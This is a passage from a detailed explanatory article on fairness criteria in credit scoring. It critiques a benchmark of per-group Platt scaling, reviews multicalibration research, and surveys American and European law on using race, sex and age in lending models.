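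Among defaulters, however, group A's average rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the gap with group B grows from 17.5 to 37.5 points. A lender with a cut-off of 0.75 would also approve every applicant whose record it had ignored, including those it had good reason to refuse. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates among repayers, since those rates depend on the share of each group's repayers who meet the cut-off.

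Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated score can meet the requirement with fewer errors if the lender can't improve the original scores. They acknowledge that two of the earlier objections to lotteries apply to their method. It makes one group worse off without helping the other, and it harms members of that group at random.

Sometimes even this is impossible. Withholding information can't lower the average score of group A's repayers below 0.80, the score given to everyone in the group whose record the lender ignores, so it works only if group B's repayers already average at least 0.80. In the three-score example from the previous section, group B's repayers average 0.77 and group A's base rate is 0.87, so the lender cannot equalise the repayers' averages. Matching the defaulters' averages fails there for a similar reason.

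The method had mixed results on real data:

- **Income:** It equalised the false negative rates of men and women on the Adult data but widened the gap in false positive rates.
- **Heart disease:** Pleiss and colleagues matched a weighted sum of the two error rates for middle-aged and older adults. This cost little, because the sums were already nearly equal.
- **Reoffending:** Matching the false positive rates of Black and white defendants on COMPAS was infeasible. It would have required a score worse than giving everyone in a group the same number.

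They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both. They think the most useful change is to collect better data on the group with more errors, which can narrow the gap in error rates without harming anyone.

### How much approximate fairness allows

No lender needs error rates to match to the last decimal, so the practical question is how large the gaps must be. The identity from *The Pokémon Theorem* gives an exact answer for calibrated scores:

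p_B(R_A − R_B) + (1 − p_B)(D_A − D_B) = (p_A − p_B) × (1 − (R_A − D_A)).

The left side is a weighted average of the gaps between groups among repayers and among defaulters. On the right, R_A − D_A ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. When this difference is 0.4, the average gap is 60 percent of the difference in base rates. If base rates differ by 2 points, the average gap is 1.2 points, and if they differ by 20, it is 12 points.

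A small departure from calibration removes only a small part of the gap. To remove a 12-point gap without changing R_A − D_A, the lender would have to understate group A's average chance of repaying by 6 points and overstate group B's by 6, or misstate the two averages by other amounts that add up to 12.

*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) shows the same pattern in real data. A logistic regression trained on the Florida records to predict reoffending reached an AUC of 0.72. Its average predictions were close to the actual reoffending rates, which were 54 percent for Black defendants and 40 percent for others. Among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 48 percent for Black defendants and 36 percent for others. Among those who did, it was 62 and 47 percent. Because the model is weak, these gaps of 12 and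 15 points between people with the same outcome are close to the 14-point difference in base rates.

Equal error rates and equal approval rates also trade off against each other. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least

|p_A − p_B| × (TPR − FPR).

In the table above, TPR − FPR is 0.625 and the base rates differ by 20 points, so the sum must be at least 12.5 points. The version with equal error rates meets this limit exactly, with approval rates of 75 and 62.5 percent. McNamara proves that whenever error rates are equal, the approval gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. Equal error rates therefore always narrow the approval gap without closing it, and McNamara accepts that this can be seen as a kind of affirmative action.

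Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually accept differences of a few percentage points between groups, and that many models then have roughly equal FPR, FNR (1 − TPR) and PPV across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. They support this with a mathematical analysis and experiments on five real data sets. Kozodoi and colleagues likewise report that several criteria can hold approximately at once in credit scoring, although they measure sufficiency by the gap in PPV at a cut-off.

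This is consistent with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibration and equal averages can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or the prediction is approximately perfect. A supplement to *On Fairness and Calibration* proves a similar result and describes a conflict that weakens smoothly as the requirements loosen. Bell and colleagues mostly describe how much room there is to satisfy the requirements approximately when the base rates are fairly close.

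Part of Bell and colleagues' argument is weaker than it looks, because their exact formula replaces PPV with accuracy, which is much easier to equalise. If FPR and FNR are both 20 percent in every group, accuracy is 80 percent whatever the base rate, but PPV is 94 percent in a group with a base rate of 80 percent and 86 percent in a group with a base rate of 60 percent. For PPV itself, they had to rely on computation and approximations. They count combinations of error rates that are arithmetically possible, but a lender's data may not be good enough to achieve any of them.

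They also find more solutions when the decision maker can select only a few people, partly because selecting few people limits how high the TPR can be. A lender that approves 2 percent of a group with a base rate of 80 percent can't have a TPR above 2.5 percent, so TPRs in such groups can't differ by much in percentage points, however unfairly the lender chooses.

For lending, a tolerance of a few points in PPV can be too loose. If the repayment rates are 90 and 85 percent, and both groups have a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 40 percent, the PPVs are 95.3 and 92.7 percent, which would count as equal under a 5-point tolerance. But 4.7 percent of approved borrowers default in the first group and 7.3 percent in the second, so expected losses are about 50 percent higher in the second group. A lender who treated the groups as equal when setting prices would make a large error.

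Passing several approximate tests does not establish that a lender treats groups alike, either. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that no finite checklist of criteria can. Each criterion compares one average between the groups, such as the share of applicants above a cut-off, so any finite list leaves other possible differences unchecked. This holds even when base rates are equal. In experiments, the best possible checklists needed between 2 and 30 criteria to account for 90 percent of the squared difference between the groups. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision, so the theorem is a reason to choose criteria carefully rather than add more.

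### Which equality to give up in lending

Independence is the hardest criterion to justify because it requires equal approval rates regardless of who can repay. In its credit case study, under the cost assumption mentioned earlier, *Classification* finds that with equal approval rates, the share of would-be defaulters who get loans is more than three times as large in the Black group as in the Asian group. It also reports, citing the original analysis by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), that a single cut-off earns more than separation, which earns more than independence.

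The dispute between separation and calibration is more even. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation for credit scoring because it keeps the risk of a wrongful refusal or a harmful loan the same for every group, and because it penalises a model that works well only for the majority. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who introduced the criterion to machine learning, also used lending as their example.

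The strongest reason for separation is that, under a single cut-off, good borrowers are refused credit because the score predicts poorly for their group. *Classification* suggests that measuring error rates by group gives decision makers an incentive to collect better data and build better models. McNamara describes the people who lose out as atypical members of their group, whom the algorithm in effect stereotypes.

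Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates, like PPVs, depend on the mix of risks in each group and are therefore a poor guide to how a lender treats anyone. In group A in the table, the lender approves 50 of 200 would-be defaulters. If an advertisement attracts another 200 applicants who are certain to default, and the lender refuses them all, the FPR falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, even though the decisions for the original applicants stay the same. Baer and colleagues also consider separation a poor criterion and worry that elaborating on it obscures its flaws.

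Hedden makes the case with an example in which both groups can have the same base rate. People with coins of known bias are sorted into two rooms, and a predictor reports each coin's true chance of landing heads. In a simple version, half the coins in one room have a 90 percent chance of heads and half have a 10 percent chance, while in the other room the chances are 60 and 40 percent. Half the coins in each room land heads. If the predictor announces heads whenever the chance exceeds 50 percent, it wrongly announces heads for 10 percent of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40 percent in the second. The predictor applies the same rule to everyone and uses all the available information, so it's hard to see how it treats anyone unfairly.

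The example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair. It is less persuasive about lending, because a coin's bias is a fixed physical fact, while a borrower's predicted risk depends on the information the lender has collected. If good borrowers in one group look risky because their files are thin, the gap in error rates indicates a problem that better data might solve. A calibration check would not reveal this problem, just as it did not reveal the redlining described earlier.

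Statistics alone cannot settle the dispute. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as prima facie wrongful discrimination. Under that definition, a gap in rates between groups is at most evidence of unfairness, and a judgment also depends on what caused the gap and whether the lender could have avoided it.

Extra loans can harm the borrowers who receive them, which complicates the case for separation. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how loans change credit scores over time. It shows that approving more people from a disadvantaged group, to equalise either approval rates or TPRs, can lower the group's average score if too many of the new borrowers default. In the three-score example, raising group B's TPR to group A's 93 percent would require about 314 extra loans to people with a score of 0.60. About 188 would repay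 and 126 would default, and the lender would lose about $377,000. If repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, these borrowers would lose an average of 15 points.

Supporters of separation can answer that refusal harms people too, in ways that a model of credit scores may leave out. The 188 people who would have repaid might have used the money to start a business or move closer to work. The lender could also equalise the TPRs by refusing more applicants from group A, which would spare group B the defaults but help nobody.

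The harm from extra loans depends on the applicants' true chances of repaying, so a lender who cares about error rates still needs a calibrated score. With the point changes above, a loan raises a borrower's expected credit score if the chance of repaying exceeds two-thirds, while the lender in the example breaks even at 0.75. A loan at 0.70 would raise the borrower's score by 7.5 points on average and cost the lender $400. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.70 would reduce wrongful refusals without harming the new borrowers on average, but the lender can find such a cut-off only if a score of 0.70 means a 70 percent chance of repaying in group B. So it makes sense to calibrate the score within each group first and argue about error rates when choosing the cut-offs.

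## A test of per-group Platt scaling on seven credit data sets

Kozodoi and colleagues compared per-group Platt scaling with seven other fairness methods on real loan data and judged it inadequate for credit scoring. On average, the scaling lowered profit and widened all three fairness gaps they measured, including the gap in PPV, their measure of sufficiency. The results for individual data sets are better than the averages on profit and PPV but look much worse on approvals of young applicants. None of the measures tests calibration within groups.

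### Eight methods and one sensitive group

The data sets come from public sources such as the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the competition site Kaggle and the PAKDD data-mining contests. They range in size from german, with 1,000 loans, to homecredit, with about 307,000. The others are bene, taiwan, uk, pakdd and gmsc (from Kaggle's "Give Me Some Credit" competition). In all seven, the sensitive group is applicants under 25.

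The public code of Kozodoi and colleagues lists the eight methods, which cover all three points at which a lender can intervene:

- **Before training:** Reweighting gives some borrowers more weight, so that group and repayment become unrelated in the training data. The disparate impact remover shifts the values of each feature until the two groups look alike.
- **During training:** The prejudice remover penalises any dependence of the predictions on the group. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess the group from the predictions, and trains the scoring model to defeat it. A meta-algorithm maximises accuracy subject to a chosen fairness constraint.
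- **After training:** Reject option classification reverses decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. The equalized odds processor changes some decisions at random until error rates match. The third method is per-group Platt scaling.

Kozodoi and colleagues paired each method that needs a separate scoring model with four kinds of base model, and compared each result with the same base model without the correction. They fitted the corrections on validation folds, which are parts of the data held back from training. They measured profit per euro lent and the gaps between young and older applicants in approval rates, error rates and PPV.

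| Measure | Average change with Platt scaling | Results by data set |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per euro lent | 27% lower | Rose in four, level in one, fell sharply only in taiwan |
| Approval-rate gap (independence) | 85% wider | Wider in all seven |
| Error-rate gap (separation) | 108% wider | Wider in all seven |
| PPV gap (sufficiency) | 85% wider | Narrower in bene, taiwan and gmsc, wider in the other four |

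The paper reports the fairness results as gains of −85, −108 and −85 percent. The negative signs must mean that the gaps widened rather than narrowed, because a gap cannot shrink by 108 percent.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that the methods that work during training performed best, with a good balance between profit and fairness. They also found that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

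Correct calibration can widen gaps in approval and error rates if young borrowers default more often than their raw scores imply, so wider gaps do not by themselves show that Platt scaling failed. Kozodoi and colleagues prefer separation, so a method that widens error-rate gaps does badly by their standard. The drop in profit and the wider PPV gap are more surprising, since a well-calibrated score should help a lender make money.

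### Averages of percentages

The average changes in profit and PPV look worse than the results by data set. One likely reason is the order of the arithmetic. Averaging the percentage changes of many runs can give a very different answer from averaging the gaps themselves and then comparing them. Here is an invented case with four runs:

| Run | PPV gap before | PPV gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
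| 1 | 10 points | 5 points | −50% |
| 2 | 10 points | 5 points | −50% |
| 3 | 10 points | 5 points | −50% |
| 4 | 1 point | 5 points | +400% |
| Average | 7.75 points | 5 points | +62.5% |

The average PPV gap falls by about 35 percent, but the average of the percentage changes is a 62.5 percent increase. Run 4 dominates the second average because its gap was close to zero before correction. Gaps this small are fairly common in uncorrected models, particularly in small samples, where the gap varies by chance, and any correction to such a model can multiply the gap several times.

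Percentage changes in profit have the same problem when profit starts near zero. A fall from a profit of one cent per euro to a loss of one cent counts as −200 percent. If the seven data sets had equal weight and profit had not changed in six of them, it would have had to fall by an average of 189 percent in taiwan to produce the reported 27 percent fall, and some taiwan runs would have had to go from profit to loss. Profit rose in four data sets, so the 27 percent figure is a poor guide to what a lender should expect from the method.

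The levels are easier to interpret, but they still don't support Platt scaling. The PPV gap grew in more data sets than it shrank in, and the profit results do not show who the correction made worse off.

### Young applicants almost disappear

The appendix gives each method's overall approval rate and the gap in approval rates between the two groups. Together with the share of applicants who are young, these are enough to work out how many young applicants got loans. Let r be the overall approval rate, q the share of applicants under 25, and g the approval rate of older applicants minus that of young ones. The approval rate of young applicants is then

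y = r − (1 − q)g.

For example, if the lender approves 40 percent of all applicants, a fifth of applicants are young and the gap is 10 points, then y is 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 32 percent. If the gap widens to 49 points and the overall rate stays the same, y drops to just under 1 percent.

Something close to this seems to have happened in two of the real data sets.

| Data set | Young applicants approved, uncorrected model | Young applicants approved, Platt scaling |
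|---|---|---|
| uk | About 31% | About 1% |
| gmsc | About 32% | About 0.2% |

These figures are calculated from the paper's rounded tables and do not appear in the paper itself. Rounding could noticeably change a figure as small as 0.2 percent. The calculation also assumes that older applicants had the higher approval rate in every run, because the tables report only the size of the gap. Even with a generous allowance for both, the correction seems to have denied credit to nearly all young applicants. The overall approval rate within each data set hardly varies between methods, so the loans they would have received must have gone to older applicants.

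The small number of approved young applicants probably explains the best PPV result in the experiment. On gmsc, the PPV gap after Platt scaling is zero, which looks like perfect sufficiency. But if the lender approves 0.2 percent of young applicants, it approves only two in a group of one thousand, and their PPV can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. In a run where the lender approves no young applicants, the PPV is zero divided by zero, and the software has to substitute a value. Depending on that value, a group with no loans can count as having no gap.

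So gmsc should not count in favour of the method, which leaves it better on PPV for two data sets and worse for four. Those four results are also weak evidence, because a PPV gap, as shown earlier, does not test group calibration. The gap also contains noise that does not average out, because the tables record only its absolute value. Suppose 25 young applicants get loans and their true repayment rate is 80 percent, the same as for older borrowers. The standard error of their PPV is √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 8 points, so the measured gap would average more than 6 points even though the true gap is zero.

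### How a correction could go so wrong

Calibration might reasonably lower young applicants' approval rate from 31 percent to 25, or even to 15. A fall to 1 percent is hard to justify unless defaults among the young rose enormously and hardly any of them were good risks by the lender's standard. A faulty or very noisy curve seems a more likely explanation.

In the german data, noise alone could badly distort the curve for young applicants. Each validation fold has about 23 borrowers under 25, which is the number of loans multiplied by the share of applicants under 25 and by the share of the data in each fold. If 30 percent of them default, as in the data set as a whole, the curve is fitted to about seven defaults. By the usual formula, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(23 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46, so the 95 percent range for the repayment rate runs from about 49 to 85 percent. If the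 scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the true slope is 1, the estimated slope could fall anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.9.

When the slope is near zero, the corrected score is almost the same as the base-rate score described earlier, and all young applicants fall on the same side of any cut-off.

Even a fitted curve that is not completely flat can put almost everyone in a group below the cut-off. Suppose young applicants' log-odds follow a bell curve and 32 percent of them clear the cut-off, so the cut-off is about half a standard deviation above the group's mean. If the fitted curve lowers the mean by half a standard deviation and has only a third of the right slope, an applicant has to be 2.9 standard deviations above the mean to clear the same cut-off, and only 0.2 percent of the group are.

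But gmsc has 150,000 borrowers, so a shortage of data explains less there than in german. Two details of the fitting could matter more.

The curve in Platt scaling can take either a probability or its log-odds as input. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) tested both in simulations where the outcome was very rare, with an average probability of about 0.22 percent. Ordinary Platt scaling, which used the probabilities, did poorly even with a million observations to fit the curve, and severely underestimated the probability for the cases most likely to have the outcome. Converting the probabilities to log-odds largely fixed this. Default is less rare in gmsc, at about 7 percent, but a curve fitted to the probabilities has the wrong shape there too. As shown earlier, using probabilities as input can also overstate the risk of the safest borrowers, and a lender with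 a strict cut-off depends on those borrowers.

The other is the penalty on large slopes that some software applies by default. A common version adds half the squared slope to the log-loss. It leaves roughly a fraction I/(I + 1) of the slope in place, where

I = n × p(1 − p) × v,

n is the number of borrowers in the group, p their default rate and v the variance of the input. Take 400 young borrowers with a default rate of 7 percent. If the input is a probability with a standard deviation of 0.05, I is 0.065 and the penalty removes about 94 percent of the slope. For 20,000 older borrowers with the same figures, I is 3.3 and about three-quarters of the slope survives. If the input is log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, even the small group keeps 96 percent. A default setting that does no visible harm to the majority can therefore flatten the minority's curve almost completely.

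This explanation of the cause is a conjecture. The README of the public code lists the methods and the order in which to run the notebooks. It does not specify the input to the Platt curves, any penalty on their slopes, how the cut-offs are set or what value replaces an undefined PPV. It notes that Equation 5 in the journal version has a typo, where the group subscripts in the last term should be swapped, and that the preprint and the code have the correct version. Anyone who reruns the experiment could quickly settle the matter by plotting the fitted curves for young applicants. If the curves are nearly flat, the experiment tested a broken correction.

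The verdict of "inadequate" still fairly describes what the method did in this experiment, and a lender who used the same procedure would presumably get the same result. But it goes too far as a judgment on group calibration, because the experiment does not show that the uncorrected scores were miscalibrated for young applicants or that the corrected ones were any better.

### Newer work that measures something else

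Later papers have repeated the conclusion more often than they have tested it. *findr* (2026), which builds fairness into the training of a credit-risk model, defines sufficiency as calibration within groups. It cites Kozodoi and colleagues and the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan for the view that sufficiency is often a poor standalone target. Good conceptual arguments, such as the redlining example, support that view, but the benchmark adds little to them because it measured a different property.

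Other credit studies have the same gap. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) also compares methods, weighing fairness against lending profit, and favours a fairness index based on acceptance rates. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) does recalibrate by group, in a model that must handle changing economic conditions. The recalibration reduced the average gap in approval rates by about 2.6 percentage points and left the AUC unchanged.

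A narrower approval gap after recalibration is the opposite of what happened in the seven data sets, where the gap always widened, but the two results need not conflict. Group calibration ties the average approval gap to the gap in base rates, so recalibration can widen or narrow the approval gap depending on how large it was under the raw scores. A recalibration step may also be a different method with a similar name, one that aims directly at equal approvals. Calibration curves for each group are needed to tell which of these explains a smaller approval gap.

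### Benchmarks of the worst-calibrated group

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on multicalibration, which corrects predictions for many overlapping groups in turn. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on tabular data. For each data set they defined 10 to 20 groups, such as married people over 60, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. Their preferred measure is a smoothed version of the average distance between predicted and observed rates, which does not depend on the choice of bin edges.

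One of their data sets is UCI Credit Default, the source of the taiwan data. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the best multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst group's error by at most one percentage point, because ordinary training had left little for it to correct. This fits the sharp fall in profit on taiwan, since a correction applied to a model that barely needs it can mainly add error. It is only weak evidence, though, because the two studies used different groups and prepared the data differently.

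Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes (a simple method that treats every feature as separate evidence), which were badly calibrated to begin with, almost always improved by 0.05 or more. But a single calibration curve fitted to everyone often did as well. On Credit Default, for example, isotonic regression, which fits such a curve, tied with the best multicalibration algorithm for support vector machines and naive Bayes. The miscalibration in those models was apparently general rather than specific to any group.

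Corrections by group worked better on American mortgage applications, where multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07, even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. For neural networks, the worst group's error was lowest when 40 percent of the training data went to the correction, but accuracy was highest at 10 percent. Using 40 percent instead of 10 percent lowered accuracy by about 2 percent.

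These data come from reports that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The reports record whether the lender granted the mortgage, not whether the borrower repaid it. A model calibrated on them predicts lenders' decisions correctly for each group, including any discriminatory ones. The result therefore shows that a correction by group can work on data about borrowers, but not whether it works for predicting repayment.

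*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also uses HMDA and includes Platt scaling, apparently as a single curve for everyone. With full labels and a decision tree as the base model, Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error from 2.9 to 1.8 percentage points. The worst group's error fell from 10.6 to 9.1 points, a change well within the variation between the ten repetitions, and was still about five times the average. Part of that difference is inevitable because the worst of many noisy estimates is always high, but a single curve also can't close gaps between groups.

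Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training is enough to calibrate a model within each group. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) revisited this question, which Hansen and colleagues had studied, and found that ordinary training often fell short, while the paper's own correction reliably worked. The groups in the Hansen study are easier to calibrate because they are mostly defined by features available to the model. Lenders face a harder problem with traits such as race, which the law keeps out of the model and which can be only partly inferred from the credit file.

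### What would settle the question

The audit of an online lending platform described earlier comes nearest to that case. Another version of it, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), reports an AUC of 0.665 for the model without race and sex and 0.667 for the model with them, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely. Someone who compared the models only on ranking would have missed the improvement in calibration and concluded that adding race and sex achieved nothing.

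But the audit put race and sex into the model itself, and it had to guess both. A decisive test of per-group Platt scaling would use recorded group membership and actual repayment, and would compare four scores on the same new borrowers:

1. The original score, from a model that does not use the group.
2. The same score after one Platt curve for everyone.
3. The same score after a separate Platt curve for each group.
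4. A score from a model that includes the group as an input.

The most important comparison is between one curve shared by all groups and a separate curve for each. Kozodoi and colleagues compared separate curves only with the original score, which mixes the benefit of any calibration with the benefit of splitting by group. The fourth score would show how much a lender loses by correcting the model's output rather than the model itself. All Platt curves should take log-odds as input, and researchers should either leave the slope unpenalized or choose a penalty deliberately and report it.

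The main outcome should be each group's calibration curve, with confidence intervals. A single number is also useful for comparing many models. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes averaging the difference in outcomes between groups at each score, with more weight on scores where both groups are well represented. This measures sufficiency much more directly than a PPV gap does, but differences in opposite directions cancel. If young borrowers repay 5 points less often than older ones at a score of 0.7 and 5 points more often at 0.9, and both scores have equal weight, the average is zero. Averaging the absolute differences as well would catch this, provided the researchers subtract what chance alone would produce.

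The choice of calibration measure can change which method performs best. In a test by Hansen and colleagues on medical spending data, one multicalibration algorithm cut a decision tree's worst-group error from 0.26 to 0.16 with a binned measure, but only from 0.17 to 0.16 with the smoothed measure. A benchmark should therefore also report the Brier score or log-loss within each group, since neither depends on the choice of bins.

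Profit and approvals still belong in the test, but as absolute figures. A table of how many young applicants were approved, how many of them repaid and how much money they earned the lender would have made the collapse on uk and gmsc obvious. It would also have shown when a PPV was calculated from two people.

The groups have to be large enough to give a reliable result. The standard error of a group's log-odds falls to 0.1 when np(1 − p) reaches 100. At a default rate of 8 percent, that takes about 1,360 borrowers from the group, of whom about 109 default. At the 30 percent default rate of the german data, it takes 476, roughly twenty times as many young borrowers as one of its validation folds contained. The researchers need that many to fit the curve and about as many again to check it. The german data set has only 1,000 borrowers of all ages, so it is too small for this test.

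## Whether a lender may use group membership to recalibrate a score

Even if a better test showed that separate Platt curves work, a lender could use them only if the law allowed it. In the earlier two-group example, the lender would approve one applicant with a raw score of 0.80 and refuse another with an identical file only because they belong to different groups. If the groups are races or sexes, this is normally unlawful in the United States and the European Union, however accurate the predictions are.

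### Race and sex in American scoring models

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes. Lawyers call it disparate treatment when a lender intentionally bases a lending decision on one of these traits.

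Statistical accuracy is generally no defence for treating groups differently. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. *Manhart* was an employment case, but Regulation B is just as strict about credit scores. Its official commentary, as amended by the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reads: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable."

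Fitting a separate curve for each of two groups is the same as fitting one regression with group membership as a variable. A lender might object that the model ignores race and only the later conversion uses it, but this equivalence makes the argument weak.

Most lenders don't have the group data they would need to recalibrate a score, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about race or sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception and must request both so that regulators can monitor them. From 1 January 2028, a rule that the CFPB revised in 2026 will require many small-business lenders to collect data about the owners of firms that apply. Neither kind of lender may use the answers to judge creditworthiness.

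Lenders may also collect such data for a self-test of their own compliance. ECOA protects the results from regulators and plaintiffs if the lender corrects any likely violation. This protection covers only tests that create new information, such as a survey of past customers. Analyzing existing loan files with guessed race is legal but unprotected, so if a lender finds a large gap between two calibration curves, regulators or plaintiffs may be able to use it as evidence against the lender.

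### Separate scorecards by age

A scoring model may use age if the model is statistically sound and does not count old age against applicants aged 62 or over. The commentary to Regulation B describes "age-split scorecards", where a lender scores people in their twenties or younger on one card and everyone else on another. Using the second card does not count as scoring the age of elderly applicants under the regulation, because the card covers a wide range of ages.

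A lender could presumably split its Platt curves the same way, with one for applicants under 25 and one for everyone else. A separate curve for people over 62 would be riskier, because the lender would be penalising old age if that curve lowered a raw score of 0.80 to 0.75 while 40-year-olds kept their 0.80. Applicants under 25, the sensitive group in the benchmark by Kozodoi and colleagues, are therefore one of the few groups for which an American lender could use the method.

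### The end of the effects test

A lender can also harm a group without using group membership. Under disparate impact doctrine, a plaintiff points to a neutral policy that produces a statistically significant disparity, and the lender must show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a purpose that justifies disparities in lending outcomes. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful policy would serve the lender's purpose as well.

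In principle, this doctrine could help women whose scores overstate their risk, because the overstatement does not reflect their creditworthiness. But the lender could not correct it by fitting a separate curve for women, since that would be disparate treatment.

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for it. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists the change, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

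Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two fair lending organisations and two consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. They argue that the rule is arbitrary and exceeds the agency's authority, and that the acting director's appointment was invalid, as Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) explains. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in federal district court in Boston on 29 October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither case had a reported ruling or stay by early December, so the rule remained in force.

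The legal dispute is mainly about wording. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. The CFPB argues that this phrase refers to the lender's reasons, whereas statutes that allow disparate-impact claims contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect". Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They add that punitive damages under ECOA depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that this clause could simply distinguish degrees of intent.

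The agency's reading does not bind the courts. By the agency's count, two federal appeals courts have held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two have assumed so without deciding. Borrowers generally have five years to sue, so a court may judge today's model under a different reading of the Act. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. Many states have their own laws, and fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

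### Special-purpose credit programmes

ECOA lets lenders create special-purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Until 2026, a commercial lender could reserve such a programme for members of one race or sex if it had a written plan and the group probably would not get credit on ordinary terms.

The new rule forbids commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use other protected traits, such as religion or marital status, but only with evidence that each participant would be refused credit because of that trait. The restriction on race and sex does not apply to government or non-profit programmes. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that in June the CFPB also withdrew its guidance on setting up these programmes.

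These programmes were never a good way to calibrate scores by group. They open credit to people whom a lender would normally turn away, but calibration can lower a group's scores as easily as raise them. At most, a programme for women might have offset a score that overstated their risk, and a commercial lender can no longer set up such a programme.

### Equal treatment in the European Union

Directive 2000/43 prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, and Directive 2004/113 does the same for sex. Discrimination is direct if a lender treats someone worse because of the trait, and indirect if a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend a neutral rule by showing it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but there is almost no such defence for direct discrimination. Using separate Platt curves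 by race or sex would directly discriminate against anyone whose group's curve gave them worse terms.

The 2004 directive allowed insurers, as an exception, to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. The EU's Court of Justice struck down this exception in the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, with effect from December 2012. The case concerned insurance rather than lending, but a court would probably also reject a lender's statistical justification for treating men and women differently.

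The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, is even stricter about race, excluding data on racial or ethnic origin from assessments of a consumer's creditworthiness. It also forbids credit conditions that discriminate on grounds such as sex, language or age, but allows different terms if objective criteria justify them. How far lenders may use separate curves by age is uncertain and will depend partly on national law.

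### The Finnish decision of 2018

A Finnish case shows how equal-treatment law applies to a score that uses group membership. In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online and had no record of payment defaults. The company had scored him by sex, first language, age and place of residence, using statistics on how often people in each group had bad credit records. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

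Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company in March 2018. It found that the man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

Svea Ekonomi's method was cruder than per-group Platt scaling because it judged the man largely by group averages and did not consider his income or wealth. A lender with a detailed individual score could try to distinguish its case on that ground. But the direct discrimination is the same if changing only an applicant's sex turns a refusal into an approval, and separate curves by sex do this to applicants near the cut-off.

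The case also complicates the argument for correcting scores in women's favour. Scoring by sex probably helped the company's female applicants, but it harmed a man with a clean record.

### Sensitive data and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so a European lender can often check calibration by sex from its own records but has no data to check calibration by race.

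The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a narrow exception that permits the use of special categories of data to find and reduce bias. The Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud, and requires their developers to look for and reduce biases in the data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the permission into a new Article 4a and extended it from the developers of high-risk systems to the businesses that use them, which matters for a lender that buys its score from a credit bureau.

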